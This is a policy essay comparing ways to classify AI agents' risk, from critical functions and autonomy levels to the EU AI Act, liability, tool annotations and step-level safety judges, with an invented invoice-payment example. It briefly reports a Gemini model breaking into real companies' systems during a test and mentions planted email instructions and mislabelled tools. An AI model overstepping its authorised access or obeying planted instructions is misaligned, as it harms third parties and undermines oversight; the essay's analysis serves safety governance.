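| **Evidence so far** | Two hypothetical examples | Two illustrative profiles | Companies' own case studies |

Irreversibility is popular as a criterion probably because a company can often judge it before anything goes wrong. But it includes too much, since harmless actions such as sending a thank-you note can't be undone either. It can also miss slow damage, because whether an action is reversible in practice depends on how soon someone finds the mistake. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details, a clerk can change them back in a minute, but three months of payments may have gone to a stranger before anyone notices.

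A criterion based on sensitive data covers the harm an agent can do by reading such data. A criterion based on irreversibility handles that harm badly, at least in Hsu and colleagues' table, where reversibility does not apply to reading. IMDA's suggested checkpoint mentions editing sensitive data but not reading it, although IMDA says elsewhere that access to such data makes a failure more serious.

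Whether an agent can expand its own powers is a different kind of test. Hsu and colleagues call changes to access irreversible, which is slightly odd because an administrator can usually withdraw a permission in seconds, though nobody can undo what the agent did with it in the meantime. These actions should rank near the top because they can give the agent access to all the others. An agent that can grant itself permission to pay should probably get the same controls as one that can already pay. The lists of functions in arms control have no real equivalent, since a homing missile cannot give itself a new function in flight.

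These three tests are mostly about the consequences of an agent's mistakes, so "critical" means much the same here as it does in safety engineering. Legal effect can also raise the ICRC's separate concern that a person should make certain judgements even if a machine would make them accurately. For example, a bank that reports a customer for suspicious activity is accusing that customer of possible wrongdoing. Even if an agent's reports were always correct, the customer could reasonably object that no person had considered the accusation.

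That connection to the ICRC is an inference. Khoo and colleagues cite no ICRC work, and they explain capabilities by contrasting them with "affordances", a term from research on how people use technology. Hsu and colleagues say they borrowed their approach from safety engineering in fields such as automated driving. Both groups seem to have arrived at something like critical functions by asking what could go wrong, and neither asks which decisions a machine should not make even when it makes them well.

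## The case for classifying the whole agent

Supporters of a whole-system label would rate the agent as a whole because people buy, deploy and are held responsible for the system as a unit. A company that rates its agent's functions separately still buys the agent under one contract and switches all of it on or off together. If the agent harms a customer, a court will want to know who deployed it and who could have stopped it.

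These supporters can also point to general-purpose agents, which can often reach the same result by several routes. Suppose a company requires approval for emails to customers but lets its agent manage calendars freely. The agent could write a message into a calendar invitation, which the calendar software would email to the customer. The company could define the function more broadly, as sending any message to an outsider, but someone would still have to realise that calendar invitations count. A rating of the whole agent applies whichever route the agent takes.

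A single label also looks easier to write into law. A parliament can require anyone who sells a high-risk system to test it and keep records, and an inspector can check whether a seller has done so. A law that rated functions would need an agreed list of them, and two banks using Hsu and colleagues' action classes could disagree about which class covers deleting a database.

### Levels based on the user's role

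In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to work without its user. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they give an agent the same model, tools and research task about generative AI in the United States at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
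|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans the work | Directs everything |
| **2** | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user | Edits the plan or takes over any task |
| **3** | Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks for advice along the way | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but cannot take over |
| **4** | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that needs consent | Approves or refuses |
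| **5** | Observer | Produces the finished report without consulting anyone | Reads the logs or presses an emergency off switch |

Autonomy is therefore a design choice, and a very capable agent can still ask before every step. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, certify the highest level at which an agent may run. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level. A new tool or setting would invalidate the certificate, much as it would void one of Hsu and colleagues' profiles.

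To find an agent's level, testers would first have it attempt a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If it fails, the testers would offer approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The amount of help it needed would determine its level.

This test partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. A careless agent that never consults anyone would probably fail the first round, so it would not get level 5, even though it acts alone. A reviewer might do better to look at when the agent stops for its user.

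### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risks to people grow as users give up control. They object to any system that runs with no person involved, whether it is sending money or sorting files, so a list of forbidden functions could not express their objection.

Feng and colleagues are less absolute. They accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps when nobody corrects them. But they think careful development may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. They also suggest that some material may be so complex that a user who intervened would make the result worse.

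The exception for closed environments applies only if they are really closed. In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as part of the test. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents.

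A ban on full autonomy would also be easy to avoid if it relied on Feng and colleagues' scale. A developer could move a product from level 5 to level 4 by adding a single request for approval, even for something as trivial as the format of a report. To prevent this, a regulator would have to specify which actions need approval, in effect listing the critical functions.

### Autonomy levels and legal liability

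Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, uses autonomy levels to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. It follows British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a vehicle is not criminally liable for how it drives in self-driving mode, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. In civil cases, an insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident.

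Interface also has five levels, but besides the user's role, they take into account how broad the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. A user who closely directs a simple agent would bear most of the liability for what it does, while at level 5, where the user has little control, more would fall on the developer.

In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, but in the main text it stays with users through level 3 and moves at level 4. It is therefore unclear whether a developer would share responsibility if a level 3 agent ordered the wrong goods.

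Interface suggests that level 5 agents might justify strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. For level 4 agents, it thinks whether strict liability is justified depends on safeguards, such as limits on the sites an agent can visit or sign-off for transactions. Developers would then have a financial reason to add those safeguards. But sign-off for transactions is a control on one function, so the legal treatment of the whole agent could still depend on how its developers handle payments.

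Interface acknowledges that the comparison with vehicles has limits. Britain requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised before they go on the road, and no comparable regime exists for agents. When the brief appeared in April 2025, self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence about how well the liability rules work. Users might also deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly if they expected the developer to pay for any damage, so interface would keep both users and developers partly liable.

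### The twelve scores in TrustX

A whole-system label can cover much more than autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, then places it in a low, medium or high risk tier. The dimensions include autonomy, which systems the agent reaches, what it may do there, whether anyone can undo its actions, how sensitive its data is and how data can leave.

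An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if any score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5, and low-risk if every score is 1. The autonomy level can also raise a borderline case from low to medium.

The average never makes a difference under these rules. An agent cannot average 1.5 without scoring above 1 on something, and that one score already puts it in the medium tier. Leaving aside the separate autonomy level, the tier is just the agent's highest score:

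tier = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₂)

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with typical examples of seven kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | Average | Dimensions that score 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | 2.33 | Autonomy, continuous operation, memory, data sensitivity | High |
| **Tool-using** | 2.08 | System reach, data egress | High |
| **Physical, such as a robot** | 1.92 | Autonomy, authority to act, scale of harm, reversibility | High |
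| **Decision support** | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | High |
| **Transactions** | 1.25 | None | Medium |
| **Code autocomplete** | 1.17 | None | Medium |
| **Knowledge assistant** | 1.17 | None | Medium |

The tool-using agent is in the high tier because of two dimensions. It scores 3 for system reach because it calls third-party services, and 3 for data egress because data can leave through them. If its owner restricted it to internal systems and a few controlled outputs, both scores could fall to 2. The average would drop only from 2.08 to 1.92, but the agent would move to the medium tier.

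An agent's overall risk label can depend on a couple of its capabilities. A manager who saw only "high risk" might order more monitoring of everything, when closing one external connection would have done more good. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. That rule is sensible, but it is also a good reason to assess each property separately.

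The transaction agent's score seems too low. Liu and colleagues describe agents of this kind as able to carry out payments, and their scoring guide assigns a 3 to an agent with full authority to execute transactions. Yet they give the transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, the score for an agent that can only read or advise. They also give it a 1 for reversibility, which implies that its actions can be fully undone, but payments can't be. It ends up a tier below a decision-support system that cannot act at all.

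The scores are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring as a main limitation. Still, a company that copied this example could assign the wrong tier to an agent that spends money, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from the label alone.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is already law, unlike the voluntary frameworks from Singapore. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to assess risks and provide for human oversight, among other duties. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this test.

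One way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is by being a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine, lift or medical device, or a safety component of one. The law must also require an outside body to assess the product. A safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people's health and safety, or property, if it failed.

The second half of that definition matters because software with a harmless purpose can still be a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only schedules the heating is not, because a fault would mean a cold house or a bigger bill. Purely financial loss doesn't count as endangerment, so most mistakes by an office agent would fall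 outside this route however much they cost.

The other route to the high-risk label is a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and border control. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose. The European Commission adds that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so the agent would not lose the label just because a recruiter confirmed every ranking. On an autonomy scale, by contrast, the recruiter's approval would lower the agent's level. The list also covers software that only recommends, which the ICRC's definition excludes.

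Intended purpose is harder to determine for a product with many uses. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, the answer depends on how the provider presents the product. If the provider markets it for general use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if advertisements showed the product screening job applicants.

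A company that buys a general-purpose assistant that was not high-risk and turns it into a recruitment tool may also take on the provider's duties. This is one advantage of labelling the whole system, because the duties fall on whoever decided what the system would be used for.

### The exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider exempt a system on the list if the system poses no significant risk and does one of four kinds of work:

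- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. For other systems, the provider has to examine what the system does within its broader purpose. For example, recruitment software might be exempt if it converts CVs into a standard format, but not if it scores them. Classification under the law starts with the whole system, but separating these cases requires examining its functions.

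Providers might try to exploit this by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would assess linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own.

Suppose one agent extracts dates and qualifications from CVs, another scores the applicants, and a third writes to the best ones. Together they influence who gets an interview, so all three belong to a high-risk system. An agent that books a meeting room after a person has chosen the candidates could fall outside that system if it is separable and its output does not affect the choice.

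This seems a good rule for tool pipelines, but it makes the unit of classification less obvious. Before anyone can label the whole system, they have to trace which agent's output affects which decision, and that takes much of the detailed work a single label was supposed to save.

The guidance is also long. A guide from the software vendor Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, cites a count of 148 pages for the draft on the listed uses alone, with about twenty of them on the Article 6(3) exemptions. The draft came out on 19 May 2026, and the Commission took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

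Companies have more time to work this out than they expected, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed some of their duties. Those for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

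### When a level ranks the wrong agent higher

A scale that measures only autonomy can rank an agent above one that could do more damage, as IMDA's software engineering agents illustrate. In a starker example from Feng and colleagues, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, has more autonomy than an agent with many tools that asks its user for guidance.

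Feng and colleagues avoid treating the calculator agent as the riskier one because they separate autonomy from "agency", which depends partly on what an agent's tools let it do. But the TrustX framework puts any agent at level 5 in its high tier, so an unsupervised calculator could need outside validation and perhaps approval from the company's board.

Levels can also exaggerate the difference between two dangerous agents. Feng and colleagues concede that a level 5 agent that earns money on its own poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that can do the same after a simple approval.

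A defender of levels can reply that levels are meant to allocate responsibility, and that harm can be measured separately. If the calculator agent gets a sum wrong in the background, its user has no real chance to notice, so it is reasonable for the developer to answer for the error, whether it costs five dollars or five million. The level helps determine who must pay, with the amount set by the size of the loss.

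This is a good defence of interface's proposal, which is about liability from the start. It works less well for Mitchell and colleagues or for TrustX, because both draw conclusions about risk from an agent's autonomy.

A single level for the whole agent can be too coarse even for allocating responsibility. Suppose a user approves every payment her agent makes but never sees the emails it sends, and one of those emails defames a supplier. Her control over payments has nothing to do with the harm, so a court should ask how much control she had over the emails. For that it would need a level for each function.

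### Tracking an agent as it changes

An agent can also take on a larger role than its label describes without anyone changing its software. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, give the example of a clinical system that a hospital introduces as an adviser. Doctors come to trust it and rarely override it, so in practice it makes the decisions. The hospital's paperwork still describes the system as advisory, and the hospital may still assign accountability as if a doctor were deciding.

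Engin and Hand would continuously track three dimensions: who really makes the decision (decision authority), how far the system runs without human intervention (process autonomy), and how responsibility is divided among the people and organisations involved (accountability). These dimensions can vary independently. For example, a program that flags possible fraud for an employee to review may run with little supervision but have limited authority. It would need stronger safeguards if it began declining transactions itself.

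Engin and Hand would keep categories. They compare their approach to body mass index, a continuous measure on which doctors set thresholds at 25 for "overweight" and 30 for "obese". An organisation would likewise choose thresholds for its AI systems and increase oversight when a system approached one. The EU's risk tiers could set minimum duties, and tracking could adjust oversight within each tier. They also warn against changing categories too often, which would leave companies unsure what rules apply.

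They acknowledge that the difficulty is measurement. They suggest that a hospital monitor how often clinicians override the system, which is easy to record but hard to interpret. If the rate falls from 10% to 1%, the clinicians may have stopped checking, or the system may have improved. The hospital would have to re-examine a sample of the accepted recommendations to find out which.

None of the three dimensions measures how severe the harm could be, either. A program that chooses background music and one that sets drug doses could have the same authority, autonomy and division of responsibility. Engin and Hand would let regulators set different limits for different fields, so someone would still have to judge how much harm each use could do.

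## A worked example of an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an LLM agent to pay its suppliers. The example and its figures are invented. The company receives about 200 invoices each working day, for $4,000 on average. The agent can read the invoice inbox, look up purchase orders, draft a payment, edit supplier records and release payments. The payment software rejects any payment above $50,000 and allows at most 200 payments a day.

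Nobody approves the agent's actions beforehand. The finance staff can read its log and switch it off, and every Friday they compare the bank statement with the accounts. The bank cannot recall a payment once the agent has released it.

### Rating the five functions

Engineers can apply the US military standard by following *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the armed services' joint software safety authorities (JS-SSA). As in aviation, they list a system's functions and rate the severity of each one's failure before giving each software function a criticality index. The guide is also meant for developers outside the Department of Defense.

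The table uses the action classes that Hsu and colleagues proposed for banks.

| Function | Action class | Reversibility | Worst credible loss | Who controls the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the invoice inbox** | A1, read | Not applicable | No direct loss unless data leaks | The agent, though outsiders write the emails |
| **Look up purchase orders** | A1, read | Not applicable | No direct loss unless data leaks | The agent |
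| **Draft a payment** | A3, draft for a person | Fully reversible | None until release | The agent |
| **Edit supplier records** | A5, write internally | Reversible | Staff time, if someone corrects the record before the next payment | The agent, though staff can see the change afterwards |
| **Release a payment** | A9, move funds | Irreversible | $50,000 per payment, $10 million per day | The agent, within the payment software's limits |

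Two of these entries are doubtful. Class A3 is for drafts that a person will read, but here the agent releases its own drafts. Editing supplier records is also riskier than it looks, because changing a supplier's bank account redirects later payments.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) might rate the record edits much higher. It sorts agents into five levels by what they can read and change. Level 4 covers changes that are easy to undo, such as those to drafts and editable fields, while level 5 covers payments and updates to authoritative records. A supplier record is a set of editable fields, but it is also the company's official record of where to send money, which would put editing it at level 5, the same as releasing a payment.

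Hsu and colleagues describe a more cautious arrangement for an agent that handles payment exceptions at a bank. The agent may read, analyse, draft and write internally, but the bank prohibits it from moving funds and blocks any attempt. Those permissions would cover the invoice agent's first four functions.

### One wrong payment or two hundred

The Department of Defense wrote MIL-STD-882E with physical systems in mind. Its control categories describe software that controls hardware, so a literal reading would put payment software in category 5, which requires no safety analysis. The standard's definition of monetary loss does not mention money sent to the wrong account. Applying the standard here means treating the payment system like dangerous hardware and counting misdirected money as a loss.

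On that basis, "release payment" belongs in category 1, the most autonomous, because nothing can detect a wrong payment and stop it before the money leaves. The two limits cap the loss, but they don't check whether a payment is correct.

One wrong payment costs at most $50,000, which is in the lowest severity band. The matrix then gives an index of 4, and the company only has to do some safety testing. But the agent can make 200 payments in a day:

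200 × $50,000 = $10,000,000

That is exactly the threshold of the highest band. The index becomes 1, the most demanding.

| Wrong payments counted together | Loss | Severity | Index in category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $50,000 | Negligible | 4 |
| **2** | $100,000 | Marginal | 3 |
| **20** | $1 million | Critical | 1 |
| **200** | $10 million | Catastrophic | 1 |

The standard allows any of these counts, since it defines a mishap as "an event or series of events" that causes harm.

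A little probability theory shows why the choice matters so much. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) interprets the standard's ordinary risk ratings as describing a compound Poisson process. In this model, accidents happen at random at an average rate λ, and each causes a random loss with mean μ. The expected loss per year is then

λ × μ

Suppose that once a year a fault sends a full day's payments, all at the limit, to the wrong accounts. The company could count this as one accident that loses $10 million or as 200 accidents that lose $50,000 each, and the yearly loss would be the same. But the matrix for software uses only severity and control, not the rate of accidents. If the company counts 200 accidents, the rating will reflect a loss of $50,000 and leave out the factor of 200.

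The standard's ordinary matrix, which does include probability, has a milder form of the same problem. It rates a negligible accident that happens constantly as a medium risk, but a catastrophic accident that happens only occasionally as a high risk.

The model treats accidents as a Poisson process, in which they are independent of one another, so it makes more sense to count 200 payments that go wrong because of one fault as a single accident.

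Severity is based on the worst credible harm, and the company might object that a $10 million loss isn't credible. If a fault sends the right amounts to the wrong accounts, a typical day's loss is 200 × $4,000, or $800,000, which is marginal, with an index of 3. The company could lose $10 million only if the agent also got the amounts wrong or a thief chose them. Strangers can plant instructions in emails to the inbox, so the higher figure seems safer to plan for.

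The company could also rule out the higher figure by capping daily payments in the payment software. A cap of $900,000 would still let the usual $800,000 through. The worst day would then count as marginal, and the index would go from 1 to 3 without anyone approving a payment.

### Adding an approval gate

Now suppose that a finance clerk must approve every payment before the agent can release it. Safin and Balta call this a checkpoint, a pause at a fixed step however confident the agent is. They distinguish it from escalation, where the agent decides when to ask for help. A checkpoint is the better choice here because an agent that has misread an invoice may not detect that it needs help.

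The gate can only change the control category. "Release payment" stays in class A9 because the gate does not make a payment any easier to undo, and Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it.

To reach category 3, the function needs several independent safeguards against each hazard, in addition to the clerk who now has to complete the agent's command. One safeguard might compare the account number with a number that the supplier has confirmed by phone, and another might look for duplicate invoices. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary provides little independent protection. The gate alone fits better in category 2, which requires enough time for an independent mechanism to step in, and even that rating is generous if the clerk can consult only the summary.

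| Wrong payments counted together | No gate (category 1) | Gate alone (category 2) | Gate and independent safeguards (category 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **2** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **20** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **200** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The gate alone does not change the index for a full day's payments. With the extra safeguards, the index becomes 2, so the company can skip the code analysis. The $900,000 daily limit had a larger effect than either, bringing the index to 3.

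The index does not measure risk, so the gate could still prevent a great deal of harm, even with a rather poor reviewer. If a fault sent every payment to the wrong account and the clerk noticed only one wrong payment in ten, an average of nine payments would get through before the clerk caught one. If the clerk then switched the agent off, the average loss would be at most 9 × $50,000, or $450,000.

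That calculation assumes that the clerk has a separate chance of noticing the fault in each payment. If the approval screen takes its account numbers from supplier records that the agent can edit, every wrong payment will look correct, and a clerk who misses the first will probably miss all 200. The clerk therefore needs the authority to refuse a payment and a source of information that the agent cannot change. Even a clerk who did nothing else for eight hours would have only 2.4 minutes per payment.

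### One level for the whole agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its levels by the user's role. On that scale, the invoice agent starts at level 5, with the finance staff as observers, and the gate moves it to level 4, with the clerk as approver. Safin and Balta would say that the agent moves towards level 4 only at the step with the checkpoint. It still edits supplier records without asking anyone.

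The two methods give the company different instructions.

| | Before the gate | After the gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Criticality index of "release payment", counting a full day** | 1: analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth | 1 with the gate alone; 2 with independent safeguards, which removes the code analysis |
| **User-role level of the agent** | 5: give staff good monitoring tools and a reliable off switch | 4: decide which actions need approval, and keep approvers from rubber-stamping them |

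Engineers can use the index to see which function to work on and how much work it needs. The level is more useful to the finance staff because it shows what their job is. A clerk who still thinks of herself as an observer may not realise that she is now supposed to stop bad payments.

But the level doesn't depend on the amounts. If the company reduced the limit from $50,000 to $50 per payment, the most it could lose in a day would be $10,000, and the ungated agent would still be at level 5. Feng and colleagues consider level 4 ideal for work with many low-stakes decisions, and level 1, where the user directs everything, well suited to high-stakes work. A company that followed this advice might have the clerk start each payment herself. It would first need to rate the function, because the level wouldn't show that $10 million was at stake.

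Hiring the clerk might not change the agent's label under the TrustX framework of Liu and colleagues. The agent would leave level 5, but a top score for irreversibility would probably keep it in the high-risk tier.

### Judgments left to the company

Neither method determines how finely to divide the agent's work. The company could treat payments to each supplier as a separate function. If each supplier sent one invoice a day, no function could lose the company more than $50,000 a day, and every index would be 4, although the agent would be as dangerous as before. Dividing payments by amount is easier to defend. Suppose the software required approval only for payments over $4,000. The smaller payments could lose the company at most $800,000 a day, which gives that function an index of 3, and the clerk would have fewer payments to read. The company would have to watch for large invoices split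 into small payments.

Dividing the work too coarsely causes a different problem. If "pay an invoice" were a single function, reading the inbox would get the same index as releasing the money. JS-SSA partly avoids this by having engineers assign a separate index to each software function within a larger safety-significant one.

The company also has to decide over what period to count harm. The most sensible period seems to be the longest time a fault could continue before someone noticed and stopped it, which depends on the finance department's habits as much as on the software. A day is convenient because the payment software counts by the day, but the staff check the bank statement only on Fridays, so a fault could continue for five working days. In that time the agent could lose $50 million, or $4.5 million with the daily limit of $900,000. The second figure is still in the critical band,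 so even with the limit an ungated agent would be back at index 1. If the staff checked the statement every evening and stopped the agent when something looked wrong, the index would return to 3.

Whether approval counts as control is harder to settle. The user-role level depends on how the designers intended the agent to work, so the approval gate is enough for level 4. Hsu and colleagues' tier T2 requires a person to approve every material action, and an approval log showing that reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. They also suggest testing reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals, which the system intercepts before they can do harm. The invoice agent might not reach T2 even with a careful clerk, because nobody approves its changes to supplier records.

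If the log showed that the clerk had approved all 200 payments every day for a month, at three seconds each, Hsu and colleagues would put the agent in T3 whatever its settings required. An engineer applying the military standard would have good reason to move "release payment" back to category 1.

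## Whether an agent's critical functions can be listed and checked

The invoice agent in the worked example had five functions because its owner connected it to software that could do five things. Many real agents have a web browser or a command line instead, and it is hard to list everything they could do with either.

A weapon such as the Harpy munition is closer to the invoice agent, because its makers fixed its few functions when they designed it and a reviewer can list them all. An agent that has a browser and the office manager's passwords can do anything she can do on a website, which might include ordering paper, cancelling the company's insurance or applying for a loan. If it also has a command line, it can write and run a new program.

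A company could list "runs code" as a function, but a single risk rating for it would be of little use because it covers both a script that sorts a spreadsheet and one that deletes it. Supporters of function-level classification can reply that companies choose which tools to connect and could choose narrower ones. The strength of that reply depends partly on which tools people are installing now.

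### What agents' tools can do

The largest study of these tools came out in March 2026. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP servers from GitHub and the MCP server registry Smithery. After removing duplicates, unpopular projects and entries that were not servers, Stein had 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

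A language model sorted the tools into three categories:

- **Perception** tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets.
- **Reasoning** tools analyse data or make plans, as a calculator does.
- **Action** tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone.

Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools to check the model's labels, and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use by counting monthly downloads from the two main software package registries, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers.

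| | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action tools, share of downloads** | 27% | 65% |
| **Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers** | 21% | 71% |
| **General-purpose tools, share of downloads** | 41% | 50% |
| **New servers written with detectable AI help** | 6% | 62% |

The period starts in November 2024 for the first three rows and in January 2025 for the last.

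A general-purpose tool lets an agent work in an open-ended setting, for example by controlling a browser, moving a mouse or running any code. These tools caused most of the rise in action tools. They make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads over the whole period. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% involved tools that can act. Developers are therefore adopting the tools whose functions are hardest to list. Stein notes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, while a browser can download either a necessary file or malware.

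Stein detected AI help from traces in a server's public history, such as a change that names Claude Code as co-author. The true share is probably higher, because some developers leave no trace. A server written with AI help may be as narrow and safe as any other, but people can now produce tools much faster than reviewers can read them. If agents start writing their own tools as needed, those tools may never appear in a public registry, and Stein accepts that this way of monitoring would then stop being useful.

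A more immediate weakness of the download figures is that they record installations, not tool calls. Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one search tool and nine editing tools, someone who installs it only to search still adds nine uses to the action category. The figures also leave out remote servers, private copies and tools that companies build for themselves, and they overrepresent software developers. They are good evidence that developers are installing more tools that can change things, but much weaker evidence of what agents do in other workplaces, such as insurance offices.

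They also cannot show what an agent does with a browser. The method works better for a narrow function. Stein found that the number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which is useful for a financial regulator to know.

Severity is harder to estimate from the data. Stein estimated the stakes of a tool from a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people. This method rates the occupation that a tool supports, not the tool. Software that processes medical images can get a high rating because doctors make serious decisions, even if the software cannot prescribe anything.

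### Why a tool's name is a poor guide

The command `rm -rf ./node_modules` typically deletes a folder of downloaded code, which a developer can download again in a minute, while `rm -rf /` tries to delete everything on the computer. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses this pair to show why a safety filter cannot just look for keywords. An agent would send both commands through the same tool, and only the path differs.

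*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) rates each call together with its arguments. The tiers depend on whether someone can reverse the action and how much it affects.

| Tier | Kind of call | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **R0** | Reads only | Search the calendar for a range of dates |
| **R1** | Makes a small, reversible change | Draft an email without sending it |
| **R2** | Makes a change that outsiders can see, or that affects money or privacy | Send the email to someone outside the company |
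| **R3** | Destroys something, or is hard to reverse | Delete a recurring event |

A tool that reads records could be in R0 when it fetches one record and in a higher tier when it exports all of them. Younesi's main test environment had only twenty tools, for calendars, email, files and searches, so writing the rules beforehand was feasible. A company with a thousand tools would have far more rules to write.

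There is little evidence so far that risk tiers improve an agent's behaviour. Younesi built a system in which a small model hands its more doubtful steps to a stronger one, and tested it with and without the risk information. With the same number of handoffs, both versions completed the same share of tasks. The version without risk information made one more risky mistake than the other in 52 steps, which could easily be chance.

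Rating tools by keyword takes less work. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at the bank Barclays, used groups of keywords to rate the risk of the tools in a large set of recorded agent tasks. They rated 920 tools low, 27 medium and 21 high. `run-code` is in the medium tier and `python_exec` is in the high tier, although judging by their names both run a program. `write_file` is rated medium whether the file is a shopping list or the settings that control who can log in.

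Tatsat and Shater call their scheme heuristic, and it was good enough for their research. It would be a bad basis for regulation, because a developer could move a tool to a lower tier by renaming it.

Rating each call is more accurate in principle, but it replaces the company's finished list of rated functions with a rule. Someone must apply that rule to every new call, including calls with arguments nobody expected.

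### The labels that come with a tool

The Model Context Protocol has its own risk labels, which it calls annotations. According to Nuri (2025), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, a developer's guide updated in October 2026, they are optional, and the server attaches them to each tool. Besides a display title there are four, each of them true or false:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool only reads data.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may destroy data.
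- `idempotentHint`: calling the tool twice has no further effect.
- `openWorldHint`: the tool reaches outside its local environment.

An application can use a tool's labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, gives an example. The application might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server marks it read-only, but ask the user first if the server marks it destructive.

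The specification requires applications to distrust labels from untrusted servers because whoever runs the server writes the labels. An attacker could offer a tool that deletes files and mark it read-only, and nothing in the protocol would stop the deletion. An honest developer could cause the same problem by adding a feature to a tool and forgetting to update its label.

Even accurate labels are coarse because they describe the tool rather than each use of it. The two `rm` commands would get the same labels. A browser would be accurately labeled as a tool that may destroy data and reaches the outside world, whether the agent is using it to read the news or to close a bank account.

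Hungerford and colleagues reported that developers had filed five proposals for new labels by March 2026. An interest group at the Model Context Protocol counts six proposals to change the labels. It is also considering whether a server should be able to attach labels to a tool while it is running, or to its results. This could help account for differences between calls, but the labels would still be the server's description of itself.

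### How accurately software judges a proposed action

A company could instead have separate software judge whether each call is safe before it runs. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested such judges on three sets of 1,220, 3,765 and 2,670 steps. For each step, a judge was given the task's history and the agent's next proposed action, but not the action's outcome, and had to classify the action as safe or unsafe.

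In the table, the first figure is overall accuracy. The second is the judge's accuracy on safe actions or on unsafe actions, whichever is lower.

| Judge | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-ASB | StepShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentDoG-Step 4B, the laboratory's own small model** | 96.2% / 95.9% | 89.1% / 87.9% | 98.8% / 98.2% |
| **Gemini-3.8-Flash** | 97.7% / 97.7% | 91.0% / 87.8% | 95.9% / 94.4% |
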